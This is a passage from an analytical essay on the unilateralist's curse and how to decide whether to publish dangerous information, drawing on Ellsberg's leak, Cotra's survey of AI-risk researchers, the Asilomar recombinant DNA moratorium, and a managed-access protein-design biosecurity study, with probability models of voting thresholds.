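One of their replies is that the record may be misleading, because people may remember unilateral action better when it worked out well, perhaps because the successes were rarer than the failures but more extreme. That is plausible, but it supports the principle less than it seems to, because rare but extreme successes can be an argument for letting people act alone. If nine ventures out of ten each do 1 unit of harm and the tenth does 20 units of good, the net gain is 11. Memory is also selective in the other direction, since people don't remember discoveries that cautious scientists never published.

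The record also has a more serious gap, because until recently hardly anyone acting alone could do irreversible harm on a global scale, and a disaster that ended civilisation would have left no historians to record it. For most past inventions, such as the machine gun, an inventor's restraint would only have delayed their arrival until someone else had the same idea. A favourable record from that period is therefore good evidence about ordinary innovation but much weaker evidence about releasing something like an airborne HIV variant.

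Bostrom and his co-authors also argue that the curse could have helped humanity on balance and still be a curse. If scholars of past ages were far too deferential to authority, a tendency to act rashly would have brought them closer to the right amount of boldness. The logic is sound. In the five-agent model, suppose fear of punishment already makes each agent wait for an estimate of 1.13, the threshold that a group of five ought to use. If they all then learn about the curse and add the same margin again, their threshold will be too high.

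| Estimate each of five agents waits for | Harmful action (V = −1) goes ahead | Good action (V = +1) fails to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 58% | 0.01% |
| Above 1.13, because of social pressure | 8% | 5% |
| Above 2.26, because of social pressure and added restraint | 0.3% | 58% |

In this example, social pressure alone already corrects for the curse, and the extra restraint makes the group lose most of its good actions. Bostrom and his co-authors accept that following the principle would make things worse in a group already biased against acting alone. In the 2013 version, they compare this to putting a new boot on the left foot while keeping an old moccasin on the right. This reply supports the claim that the curse exists, but not the advice to hold back, because whether that advice is right depends on how much pressure an agent is already under.

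The pressure to stay silent varies. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that it has weakened in science since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win honours and prizes for being original and for being first. A scientist with a striking result has strong reasons to publish and may face little pressure not to, whereas an official who leaks a classified document risks prison. The historical objection therefore supports whistleblowers much more strongly than it supports scientists.

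The 2013 version also offers luck as an explanation. A gambler who is irrationally sure of a dice roll may still win. Luck seems unlikely to last for centuries, but Bostrom and his co-authors point out that the outcomes may be connected, making all the separate decisions one large bet on the benefits of science that happened to pay off. If luck is the explanation, people today should simply adopt the principle, but if the curse was offsetting excessive deference, they first need to know whether that deference has gone. History contains only one such bet, so the record can't show whether it was a lucky gamble or a wise policy.

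### Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers

The whistleblower in the published version is Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War. The 7,000 pages showed that the government had lied to the public about the war from the beginning, according to The Intercept (2023). Bostrom and his co-authors presume that most people cleared to read the study thought leaking it would do harm. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have expected to lose and kept quiet. Bostrom and his co-authors admit that this outcome might seem undesirable.

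A common objection is that the model did not apply to Ellsberg, because his colleagues did not share his aims. Many of those who could have leaked the papers had worked on the policies that the papers discredited. If they kept quiet to protect themselves or their department, their silence was not evidence of whether publication would do good.

The principle still applies to Ellsberg despite the objection, because someone can be in a unilateralist situation whatever his colleagues' motives. But the objection undermines the reason for following the principle, even if the colleagues were public-spirited but afraid. In the earlier example, learning of four colleagues' negative estimates cut an agent's confidence that acting would do good from 75% to 11%. Suppose instead that he knows only that they did nothing, and that fear of prison would have stopped any of them whose estimate was 2 or lower.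 Only about 8% of estimates would be higher than that, so their inaction lowers his confidence only to about 63%, and he still has good reason to act.

This objection is risky to rely on, however, because anyone who wants to defy a group can tell himself that its members are corrupt or cowardly. Some of the people who declined to release the papers shared Ellsberg's aims, though they may have been worried about their careers. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The Pentagon Papers*, he first tried to persuade several anti-war senators to read the study into the Congressional Record or hold hearings on it, and none did.

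More people were also involved in the leak than the example suggests. According to Columbia Magazine's *The Columbia Guide to the Pentagon Papers Case*, a copy of the study was stored at RAND, a research institute that advised the military. RAND's president insisted on letting Ellsberg see it, despite the worries of Morton Halperin, who had helped put it there. "I knew he would leak the papers," Halperin says. A colleague, Anthony Russo, helped Ellsberg copy them. Ellsberg writes in his memoir, excerpted in *Daniel Ellsberg’s Relations with Neil Sheehan, as Told in “Secrets”*, that he had also given parts of the study to three researchers at a left-wing think tank, who knew about his efforts in Congress.

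Ellsberg did not control the final step either. Neil Sheehan, the *New York Times* reporter who obtained the papers from him, lied to him, according to The Intercept. Mother Jones' *Consider the Source* (2021) reports that Sheehan agreed to Ellsberg's conditions but may never have meant to keep them. In a 2015 interview, Sheehan said he had decided that the material was too important and too dangerous to leave in Ellsberg's hands. Ellsberg had spent months consulting people and looking for an official route, and then someone more determined took the decision away from him. This matches how such decisions get made in the model, although many people think this one turned out well.

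Bostrom and his co-authors avoid the conclusion that Ellsberg should have kept quiet by widening the imagined vote. Many outsiders might have voted for the leak, and the 2013 version of their paper mentions the American public and opponents of the war around the world. It also explains why the choice of voters matters, using the example of a cartel of mafia bosses that any member could break up by leaving. If the bosses all deferred to one another, the cartel would last longer and everyone else would be worse off. Similarly, a rule that officials should defer to other officials would help a government keep its secrets whether or not it deserved to.

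Polls from June 1971 give some idea of how the wider vote might have gone. Gallup (2021) reports that 57% of American adults had heard of the *Times* articles, and that 58% of those thought the newspapers were right to publish, against 29% who thought they were wrong. Even half of the Republicans in that group approved. The timing favored approval, because people answered after the articles had appeared and could see that no obvious disaster had followed. The approval figure also covers only people who had heard of the articles, so those who approved made up only about a third of all adults.

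The public's answer also depended on the question. *Public Opinion Quarterly*'s survey of Harris polling, *The Polls* (1971), records that 70% of Americans agreed that such documents should stay unpublished if there was any doubt about national security, but 58% also agreed that a democracy has to tell people the truth about how it got into the war. Someone in Ellsberg's position would have kept quiet if he imagined a vote on the general rule, but released the papers if he imagined a vote on them in particular.

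Widening the vote therefore saves the principle but makes it less definite, since a determined leaker can choose the voters and the question that favour him. The principle is still useful, because it is hard to think of any large group of ordinary people who would knowingly vote to release the recipe for an airborne HIV variant. The wider vote probably gives a clear answer when publication would endanger the voters themselves, and a less clear one when it would mainly expose their government.

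### One objection is enough

Those who favour speaking out can also argue that the unilateralist's curse applies to withholding information. When an author shows a draft to several thoughtful readers and drops it if any of them thinks it dangerous, the most pessimistic reader decides whether it is published. An editor or forum moderator has the same power if he can block a post that all his colleagues think harmless. Such a reader, editor or moderator acts as unilaterally as an author who publishes over everyone's objections.

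In the model, an author has an 84% chance of deciding to publish a worthwhile essay (V = +1). If three readers can each veto it as well, the chance of publication falls to half, and with nine such readers it falls to 18%. An author who gives many readers a veto will therefore publish very little, however good his work is. The principle of conformity doesn't support giving everyone a veto, because a lone objector is also supposed to hold back from using it.

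The philosopher William MacAskill (2022) calls this the "bureaucrat's curse" in *EA and the current funding situation*, which discusses effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In his experience, its members were too cautious about starting projects. When someone asked for feedback and one person objected strongly, going ahead felt irresponsible even when it was right. At worst, people cited the dangers of unilateral action to argue against competition between the movement's organisations, as though each should have a monopoly.

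MacAskill adds that the harmful projects he had heard about mostly came from people who were seizing power or didn't care what others thought, rather than from people who took the curse seriously, consulted others and then went ahead. If that is generally true, warnings about the curse mainly restrain people who were already careful. But this is one insider's impression, and it concerns funding and new projects rather than secrets. MacAskill still thinks that people with shared goals should talk to one another and follow the majority when they disagree.

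A veto is easier to undo than publication. But if many people have the same information, a single reader's veto may achieve little, because it stops only one author. The most careful author then stays silent and a less careful one publishes.

An objection also need not be a veto. If a reader says that a particular paragraph would help someone make a weapon, the author can check the claim or cut the paragraph. It is harder to respond to a reader who says only that the draft is worrying, or that explaining the danger would itself be dangerous. Sometimes that will be true, but people can also say it to protect a reputation or an interest, and the author can't tell the difference. One response is to let the readers vote, which gives each of them equal power, whether they are for or against publishing.

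Some online forums already do something similar after publication, by letting readers vote posts up or down. If a user posts somebody's home address, most readers will vote the post down, which may discourage others from doing the same. But the votes come too late to keep the address private. They are also least reliable when only a few experts can see the danger, because everyone else may vote the post up for being interesting.

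### Thinking alone and acting together

One proposed compromise is to think independently but act jointly. People would form and defend their own opinions, however unpopular, but rely on many people's opinions when making an important decision. This is close to the norm of complying in action while defying in thought, but here the joint decision is worth trusting because people thought independently.

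Suppose 90% of a population take their view of some question from one admired teacher. A proposal he likes will win a large majority, while one he dislikes will look like the project of a reckless few, even if the other 10% came to support it from many different starting points. A majority vote is then no more reliable than the teacher's judgement alone, because the 90% have contributed only one opinion.

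The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has used the same idea to improve predictions. If several forecasters who usually disagree all think something is likely, one should be more confident than any of them, because each has probably reached that view from different evidence. A group that discourages dissent loses this benefit. Freitas-Groff contrasts the principle of conformity with the work of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that groups make terrible decisions because their members conform too much. MacAskill similarly worried that people in effective altruism might defer too readily to those with a reputation for being clever.

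The compromise works well for building something or releasing an organism, since people can debate such a project for years without carrying it out, but less well for publication. People cannot debate the details of a secret in public without revealing it, and someone who writes an essay about how governments will react to a technology has acted as soon as he posts it. He could discuss it with a few others in private first, but he would lose the criticism of strangers, who are most likely to disagree with him for independent reasons.

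### Open strategy, closed technical detail

Another proposal is to keep the technical details of dangerous technologies secret but discuss the risks, and the strategy for dealing with them, in public. Its supporters argue that an attacker needs working instructions for only one method, while defenders need to know about all the risks and how they compare, or they will prepare for the wrong ones. If a separate closed group studies each risk, nobody can make that comparison. Supporters think the lack of comparison has already led people to give too much attention to asteroids and too little to biological threats.

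They would judge a disclosure by its effect on humanity's chance of survival:

value of disclosure = gain from better preparation − loss from what malicious readers learn

Supporters of speaking out expect a general account of a risk to bring large benefits and do little harm. An idea that came to an amateur in a day has probably already occurred to specialists, and to the intelligence service of any state that might use it. If the idea is already in print, repeating it adds little danger. Attempts to suppress an idea can also draw attention to it, and keeping discussion within a private network shuts out people who might have helped. To limit the remaining danger, supporters recommend writing for specialists in an unsensational style and describing possible defences alongside the risk.

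Opponents reply that strategy and technical detail can be difficult to separate, because the general idea is sometimes the hard part. They also find the comparison with intelligence services too reassuring, since an unskilled criminal or terrorist could pick up the idea from an article. And they doubt the benefits of speaking publicly. In biology, the people who can act on a risk are often few and easy to identify, so warning them privately may achieve most of what a public warning would, with much less danger.

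Much of this disagreement depends on the field. A private warning works when a few laboratories or officials can fix the problem, and public discussion is more valuable when the remedy requires legislation or public money. But both sides mostly consider what criminals and terrorists could learn to make or do. They leave out the harm or good that a strategic analysis could do by changing what rival governments or companies expect of one another.

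## The case for consulting others before publishing

Someone with dangerous information can ask other people whether to publish it and follow their answer, rather than keeping quiet or relying on his own judgement. Supporters of consultation agree with advocates of restraint that one person should not settle the matter alone. They also accept the point, made by advocates of speaking out, that one person who blocks publication is acting just as unilaterally. They want a wider group to decide, whether or not it chooses to publish.

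The majority norm is the simplest version of this idea. People rarely try to follow it, but Ajeya Cotra tried something close to it in 2023.

### A survey before a funding decision

Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and wanted to invite researchers to apply for grants to measure what AI systems built on large language models can do. She expected this to speed up AI development, because the measurements might attract investment and help developers improve their designs. She thought faster development was harmful, since the world was not ready for very powerful AI, but she believed that a shared understanding of the systems' abilities, and precautions tied to it, would outweigh the harm.

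To check whether she was about to fall prey to the unilateralist's curse, she surveyed 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. She sent them a page on the risks and benefits and four pages on the kinds of project she might fund. She asked for their overall view, ignoring whether the money could be better spent elsewhere. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative, none chose "negative," and four had no idea.

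Their first reactions were less favourable. Only 16 liked the idea, while 11 felt torn. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the four who had no idea, feared that the measurements would give a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for acting on bad results. Another respondent leaned in favour if the money went to small experiments, but thought that funding a $5 million training run would be bad. A count of votes leaves out such conditions. Cotra later split the proposal in two and went ahead.

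Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, a majority of 25 out of 47 would still have been in favour. A real survey is also better than an imagined vote, in which an optimist can easily assume that others share his optimism.

However, Cotra chose the voters, wrote the description of the project and told them in her invitation that she thought the benefits outweighed the harm. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people from different schools of thought, and she asked respondents to name anyone she had missed. But she was an influential funder in a small field, and she could see who had sent each reply, so a respondent who hoped for a grant had a reason to agree with her. An independent organiser and a secret ballot would have removed most of this pressure. Only strong pressure could have changed the result, though, because even a tie would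 have required twelve of the 25 supporters to be hiding their opposition.

The limits on who could vote are harder to correct for. Everyone on the list worked on AI risk, although faster AI development would affect people everywhere. The survey can't show whether outsiders would have been even keener on the project, because they welcomed faster progress, or would have objected to anyone speeding up a technology that the organiser herself thought dangerous. It does show that Cotra was not the only optimist among her peers, which was mainly what she wanted to know.

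### Who votes and how many must agree

A small bias in the choice of voters can cancel most of the benefit of voting. In the model, a majority of five unbiased people approves a harmful action (V = −1) 3% of the time. If the organiser picks five people who each overestimate the action's value by half a standard deviation on average, the majority approves it 17% of the time, slightly more often than one unbiased person deciding alone. If they overestimate it by a full standard deviation on average, the majority approves it half the time.

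The person organising a consultation can bias it unintentionally by choosing whom to ask. An author usually consults friends, who tend to like his work more than strangers would. A safety team may have the opposite bias, because its members are more likely to be blamed for a disaster than for holding back a useful paper.

The group also has to decide how many votes are enough. Cotra reported that 29 of her 30 respondents would not have voted to stop the project, a figure that counts the four who had no idea as consenting. If she had required active support, the figure would have been 25 of 30. If she had required support from two-thirds of everyone she asked, the project would have failed, because 25 is 53% of the 47 people she asked. If one objection had been enough to stop the project, the single respondent who leaned negative would have stopped it.

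The next table gives the results for different thresholds in a group of nine, with the same errors as before.

| Approvals needed out of nine | Harmful action (V = −1) goes ahead | Good action (V = +1) fails to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 0.09% | 4% |
| 7 | 0.007% | 16% |
| 8 | under 0.001% | 43% |
| 9 | under 0.001% | 79% |

A bare majority is best if the possible harm and the possible benefit are equally large and equally likely. For a dangerous secret, the harm may be much larger. Suppose each voter has an 84% chance of being right, whether publication would be good or bad. Each vote in favour then makes it 5.3 times more likely that publication would be good, relative to the chance that it would be bad, and each vote against cancels one in favour:

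odds that publication is good = odds before the vote × 5.3^(votes for − votes against)

If the odds start even, a 5–4 vote raises them to about 5 to 1, and a 6–3 vote raises them to about 150 to 1. The group should publish only if these odds are higher than the ratio of the possible harm to the possible benefit. If the harm would be twenty times the benefit, five votes out of nine are too few, but six are enough. Requiring all nine would make sense only if the harm would be more than about 100,000 times the benefit.

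The formula assumes that voters err independently, and Cotra's survey shows how much that assumption matters. Under it, a 25–1 vote would imply odds of more than a hundred quadrillion to one that the project was good, which nobody should believe. Most of her respondents said they had well-developed views of their own, but they all worked in the same small field. Adding another voter from that field may therefore help much less than adding one who learned about the subject elsewhere.

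### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists made a collective decision of this kind in the 1970s, though it concerned experiments rather than publications. They had just learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different species. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread cancer-causing genes among people and urged Berg to stop the work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg initially saw no real danger, but that Mertz gave up the experiment. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg later agreed to hold off too, because he could not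 be certain that he and his staff were safe.

Their restraint did not bind anyone else. In the summer of 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to clone animal genes in bacteria. They used frog DNA rather than a tumour virus, but they showed that the technique worked, and several other groups were planning to use it.

Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks, and the academy turned to Berg. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues responded in July 1974 with a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in postponing two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. They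 also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such work, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine. After it had lasted seven months, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Individual scientists organised the meeting, rather than governments (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Lawyers advised on legal and ethical questions, and 16 journalists covered the event. The participants decided that research should resume under strict guidelines. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as a consensus, but the decision was not unanimous, so no single dissenter had a veto.

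Several things made agreement easier than it would be for most secrets. Cohen and Boyer signed the letter along with others who were already doing this research, so the people best able to break the pause had publicly promised to keep it. The NIH funded most of the projects and could withdraw its money. The danger came from doing the experiments rather than discussing them, so the scientists could debate it in front of reporters. The pause was also easy to reverse. Within a few years researchers found that the dangers were minimal, and their excessive caution had only briefly delayed the work.

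Critics complain that the scientists gave votes mainly to themselves. Yi reports objections that they reduced the question to technical safety, leaving out broader ethical and social concerns and many of the people the technology might affect. The participants had reasons to want the research to continue. Their statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), describes the technique as promising to revolutionise molecular biology. Stanford had applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer's efforts to commercialise it led to the founding of Genentech in 1976.

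Commercial competition soon strained the rules. Scientists at the University of California, San Francisco breached them during the race to clone the insulin gene, and Yi sees little evidence that anyone was effectively regulating the technology during such races. The moratorium succeeded when it was short, had a planned end and applied to a small group whose members knew one another. It is weaker evidence that such a group can police itself for years when its members stand to make a lot of money.

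### The journal editors' agreement of 2003

Scientific journals made a similar agreement about publication. In 2001 and 2002 researchers published papers on an altered mousepox virus and a synthetic poliovirus, and some people thought the papers might help makers of biological weapons. A group of journal editors responded with a joint statement in 2003. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the journals agreed to screen papers for information especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice about whether to publish it. The procedure had no legal force, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may have helped to lift the curse.

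Without an agreement between journals, an author whose paper one journal refuses can submit it to another. Screening gives each editor better advice, but it doesn't fully solve this problem, because each journal still decides for itself. Journals would have to share their refusals or accept a common verdict to prevent this.

An editor also sees a paper late, when the researchers have already done the work and may have described it to colleagues or at conferences. They can put it online themselves, too. Some proposals for managing such risks therefore call for reviews before and during a project, when the researchers can still change what they investigate.

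### Consultation spreads the secret

An author has to tell people something about the information before they can advise him, and any of them might pass it on. Suppose the information is harmful (V = −1), each person he consults has a 2% chance of leaking it whatever the group decides, and everyone otherwise follows the majority.

| People voting, including the author | Majority wrongly approves publication | Somebody leaks | Information gets out either way |
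|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0% | 16% |
| 3 | 7% | 4% | 10% |
| 5 | 3% | 8% | 11% |
| 9 | 0.7% | 15% | 16% |

The 2% figure is only an illustration, but the pattern holds for other small leak risks. Each adviser adds the same risk of a leak, but the first few prevent many mistakes and later ones prevent very few. With these numbers, a group of nine does no better than the author alone. Cotra could safely ask 47 people because her proposal contained nothing dangerous. If it had been a secret and each person had a 2% chance of leaking it, it would probably have leaked.

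A harmful release is much more likely if the advisers do not agree to follow the vote. An author who tells four colleagues raises the number of people who could release the information from one to five. If all five act on their own estimates, the chance of a harmful release rises from 16% to 58%. So the author should ask them to promise to respect the result before sharing anything sensitive. The author could also choose people who have no means of publishing the information, or begin with a vague description. A vague description is safer but makes the advice worse, because the danger may depend on details the advisers have not heard.

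People outside the group may publish even if it votes to withhold. Suppose five people vote on a harmful release while two others, unknown to them, have made the same discovery and follow their own judgement. The information gets out 31% of the time, compared with 70% if all seven acted alone. Even if the group never made a mistake, the risk would still be 29%, because either outsider could publish. The group's vote settles the matter for everyone only if it votes to publish, since a vote to withhold binds only those who accept it.

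If the group expects someone else to release the information soon, it may prefer to publish a careful version first, so that the information at least comes with advice for defenders. But any member who wants to publish can easily use this reasoning as an excuse by predicting that somebody else will. The group therefore needs some evidence that others have the information, such as a similar paper or a known rival project.

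### Redaction, delay and restricted access

A group that cannot agree on whether to publish may still agree on what to publish, when, and for whom. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues reviewed practice in biology, computer security and nuclear technology to advise AI companies. They stress in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that disclosure is not all or nothing.

The simplest compromise is redaction, in which the author publishes the finding but leaves out the details that would help someone misuse it. Other scientists may then be unable to check the result, and a skilled reader may still work out the missing details. Delay gives defenders time to fix a problem before everyone hears of it. It helps most when there is a fix and only a few organisations need to apply it. Restricted access lets approved readers see the details while the public sees a summary. This preserves more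 of the scientific value than redaction, but any approved reader could leak the details.

For AI companies, Wasil and colleagues recommend review boards drawn from safety and security staff, and a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before each release. They also propose that researchers store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories. The time stamp would presumably let scientists prove later that they were first, so they would lose less by waiting. A similar system might have helped biologists in 1974, since, according to Yi, the moratorium made it harder to settle who had invented what.

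### The protein-design study

A Microsoft-led team combined redaction, delay and restricted access in a study that *Science* published in October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch requests for dangerous sequences. The team found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that the software missed.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a project, begun in late 2023, in which the researchers worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to study the weakness and develop fixes. They followed a practice from computer security, where people who find a flaw keep it secret until a repair is available. They announced nothing until the improved screening was widely in use.

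The researchers then had to decide how much to publish. They consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint. The team published the paper but placed the sensitive data and code under the control of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation based in Geneva. Microsoft doesn't describe a vote on the decision.

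Researchers who want the material must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do with it. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and researchers it approves sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The material is divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. The rules allow material to be released when the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the scheme permanently. Microsoft believes no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

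The scheme gives each side in the dispute part of what it wanted, which a yes-or-no vote could not have done. It also leaves much of the dispute for the committee to settle. The committee is supposed to admit legitimate scientists doing relevant research, but Microsoft doesn't explain how the committee judges legitimacy. A scientist at a famous university can probably prove it more easily than an independent researcher or one at a little-known laboratory. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, calls for "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria" for such decisions.

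An IBBIS staff member also contributed to the study, according to Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project*. That gives IBBIS useful knowledge of the material and doesn't show that the committee is biased, but a body with no part in the research would be better placed to decide whether the restrictions are still justified.

In July 2026 the same team published a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), which put the repaired software through a harder test. Two of the four tools did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. So the months of delay seem to have produced defences that worked, although better design tools could defeat them in future. The follow-up gives the overall results openly but identifies the tools only by number, and anyone who wants the supplementary data must again apply to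 IBBIS.

The access scheme was therefore still in use in 2026, but neither Microsoft nor Wittmann and colleagues report how many people have applied or how many the committee has refused. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the scheme keeps out dangerous applicants and whether it turns away honest ones.

A voluntary scheme also does not stop researchers who would rather publish everything. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes that governments, funders and other organisations restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data that AI could make especially dangerous. Nearly all other biological data would stay open, and governments would regularly reassess the limits. Such rules could bind scientists who never agreed to a vote, though a country that refused to adopt them could still release the data to everyone.

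These methods all work better for technical detail than for strategic analysis. The protein-design team could separate its data from its conclusions, and the DNA companies could repair their software before the information became public. An essay about how rival governments will behave may have no technical detail to remove. If its author restricts it to officials in his own country, a rival government that learns of it may wonder what they are planning.

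## When the argument for restraint applies

Few people on either side dispute the arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse. They disagree about how often real decisions resemble the model, which fits best under six conditions:

- Several people can act.
- One action is enough.
- They all want the same outcome.
- Their errors are at least partly independent.
- Nobody can easily undo the result.
- No other safeguard stands between a mistaken decision and the harm.

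Someone deciding whether to publish also needs to know how often such disclosures do good and whether the information will soon come out anyway.

### How many people can act

The unilateralist's curse arises only when more than one person could release the information. Someone who is the only person able to release it may still be wrong about whether to do so, but can't learn anything from others' decisions to withhold it. The number of people able to release it should include those who could soon make the same discovery, as well as those who already have.

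An author rarely knows how many people are in the same position, but a rough guess is usually enough. The corrected threshold from the case for restraint rises from 0 for one person to 0.54 for two, but only from 1.13 for five to 1.5 for ten. Mistaking ten people for five therefore does little harm. It is much worse for each of five people to think he is the only one, because they then behave like the uncorrected group, which takes the harmful action 58% of the time.

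The curse also weakens quickly if one action is not enough. If readers would ignore a claim until a second laboratory confirmed it, two of the five agents would have to publish, and the chance of a harmful release at V = −1 would fall from 58% to 18%. Something similar happens when a weapon requires several discoveries, though not for the person who makes the last one. Lewis and colleagues point out that one discovery is less hazardous when many of the others are still unknown.

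In the model, a second publication changes nothing, because the first has already released the information. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* disputes this for technical detail. It accepts that one well-meaning scientist can irretrievably release a hazard, but argues that each later citation makes the dangerous details easier to find, and it leaves citations out of one paragraph for that reason. An author deciding whether to repeat something already in print should therefore consider how much harm or good the extra attention would do. This effect is usually smaller than that of the first release, but it may not be zero.

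### Whether everyone wants the same thing

The argument for restraint relies on other people's silence being evidence that they expected harm. A company's silence is not such evidence if it is withholding a result to protect a patent, and the same objection came up about the silence of Ellsberg's colleagues. Restraint by altruists also achieves less when selfish people may release the information anyway. Even if *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* is right that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor in the spread of weapons technology, a particular altruist's disclosure could still do harm.

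Honest people can also disagree about values. Two scientists might agree on every probability and still differ over publication because one puts more weight on a small chance of mass death. Pooling their evidence would not resolve that disagreement. If the more permissive scientist publishes, he still decides for everyone, but the objection is then that he has imposed his own tolerance for risk on other people. A vote could address that objection, but the corrected threshold could not, because it depends on the assumption that there is one true value that everyone is trying to estimate.

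### When people make the same mistakes

The figure of 58% for five agents assumes that their errors are independent. To see what happens when they are not, split each agent's error into a part c that everyone shares and a private part e. Let both be standard normal and give them equal weight:

d = √0.5 × c + √0.5 × e

The errors still have a standard deviation of 1, but any two agents' errors now have a correlation of 0.5. At V = −1, an agent holds back if d is below 1, that is, if e is below √2 − c. For a given c, all five hold back with probability F(√2 − c)^5. The results for three values of c show how much this probability depends on the shared part.

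| Shared part of the error (c) | Chance that a given agent acts | Chance that at least one of five acts |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.8% | 4% |
| 0 | 8% | 34% |
| +1 | 34% | 87% |

Averaging over all values of c gives the overall chance of a mistaken action:

1 − ∫ f(c) F(√2 − c)^5 dc ≈ 0.41

So the chance is about 41%, compared with 58% for independent errors and 16% for identical ones. Adding agents still raises the chance, but more slowly. With twenty agents, it is about 65%, compared with 97% for independent errors.

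Correlation has the opposite effect on a vote.

| Five agents, V = −1 | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent is enough | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 11% | 16% |

The curse is therefore weaker in a closely knit field than the basic model suggests, but the field also gains less from consulting its own members. With an unlimited number of voters, the private errors would cancel out, but the majority would still be wrong whenever the shared error was large enough to make a harmful action look good, which happens about 8% of the time.

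In this calculation the shared part is as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. A lasting bias in one direction is worse. Suppose everyone in a field overrates publication by 1.5 standard deviations, perhaps because they all owe their careers to it. At V = −1, each of them is wrong 69% of the time, and a majority of five is wrong 83% of the time. Adding more voters would make the wrong answer more likely. Bostrom and colleagues say that voting tends to reduce bias, provided that people's biases are at least partly independent.

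A higher personal threshold for disclosure helps when a group is too optimistic, because it prevents some mistakes regardless of their cause, but it makes the effects of shared pessimism worse. A group can't learn which bias it has through restraint or voting, so it needs outside evidence, such as records of how past disclosures turned out or advice from people with different training and nothing to gain.

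Outsiders may have their own blind spots, especially about technical dangers. A commenter on *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse* points out that voting then works only if the experts explain their reasons, and an expert who does so can look much like a lone objector trying to shut down a discussion.

### When most disclosures do good

So far the threshold calculation has assumed that good and bad actions are equally common. Suppose instead that a certain kind of disclosure is worth +1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so that about five in six do good. An agent who estimates a disclosure's value at x should then expect it to be worth (1 + x)/2, halfway between the average and his estimate. This is zero at x = −1, so if he is the only one able to publish, he should do so unless his estimate is below −1.

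With a second agent whose estimate is y, the best guess from both is (1 + x + y)/3. The method that gave a threshold of 0.54 before now gives

T = √(2/3) × f(a)/F(a) − 1, where a = (T − 1)/√6

which has the solution T ≈ −0.1. The same calculation works for other averages and larger groups.

| Average value of such disclosures | Threshold for one agent | Two agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
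| −1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 1.13 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

In every row, agents should be more cautious because of the curse. Adding a second agent raises the threshold by 0.9 in the bottom row, compared with 0.54 in the middle row, because silence is more surprising when most disclosures are worth making. But agents should still publish often. An agent in a group of two should publish even if his own estimate is exactly zero. In a group of five using the threshold of 0.7, a typical disclosure, worth +1, is published about 99% of the time. A harmful one, at −1, is published 19% of the time, compared with 97% if each agent used the threshold for someone acting alone.

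The size of the stakes matters in much the same way. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* notes that someone might reasonably publish a paper he thinks will probably do harm, if the possible benefit is large enough compared with the possible harm. If five scientists' impressions are each right 75% of the time, and only one of them has a favourable impression, the odds are 27 to 1 that the paper would do harm. That scientist should still publish if the possible benefit is more than 27 times the possible harm.

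Much of the disagreement over whether to publish is therefore about which publications to average over. The average for scientific papers in general gives a favourable starting estimate, while the average for recipes for pathogens does not. Authors can easily pick the comparison that suits them, so it is safer to use one that a critic of publication would accept as fair.

### When someone else will publish anyway

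The threshold calculation treats silence as permanent if nobody else acts. In practice, other people may make the discovery next year or change their minds, and then silence only delays disclosure.

When more people have the information, the curse is stronger, but one person's restraint delays publication less. Suppose each of the others would take ten years on average to publish, with the same chance in every month. If there are four others, the first will publish after two and a half years on average. If there are twenty, the average is six months.

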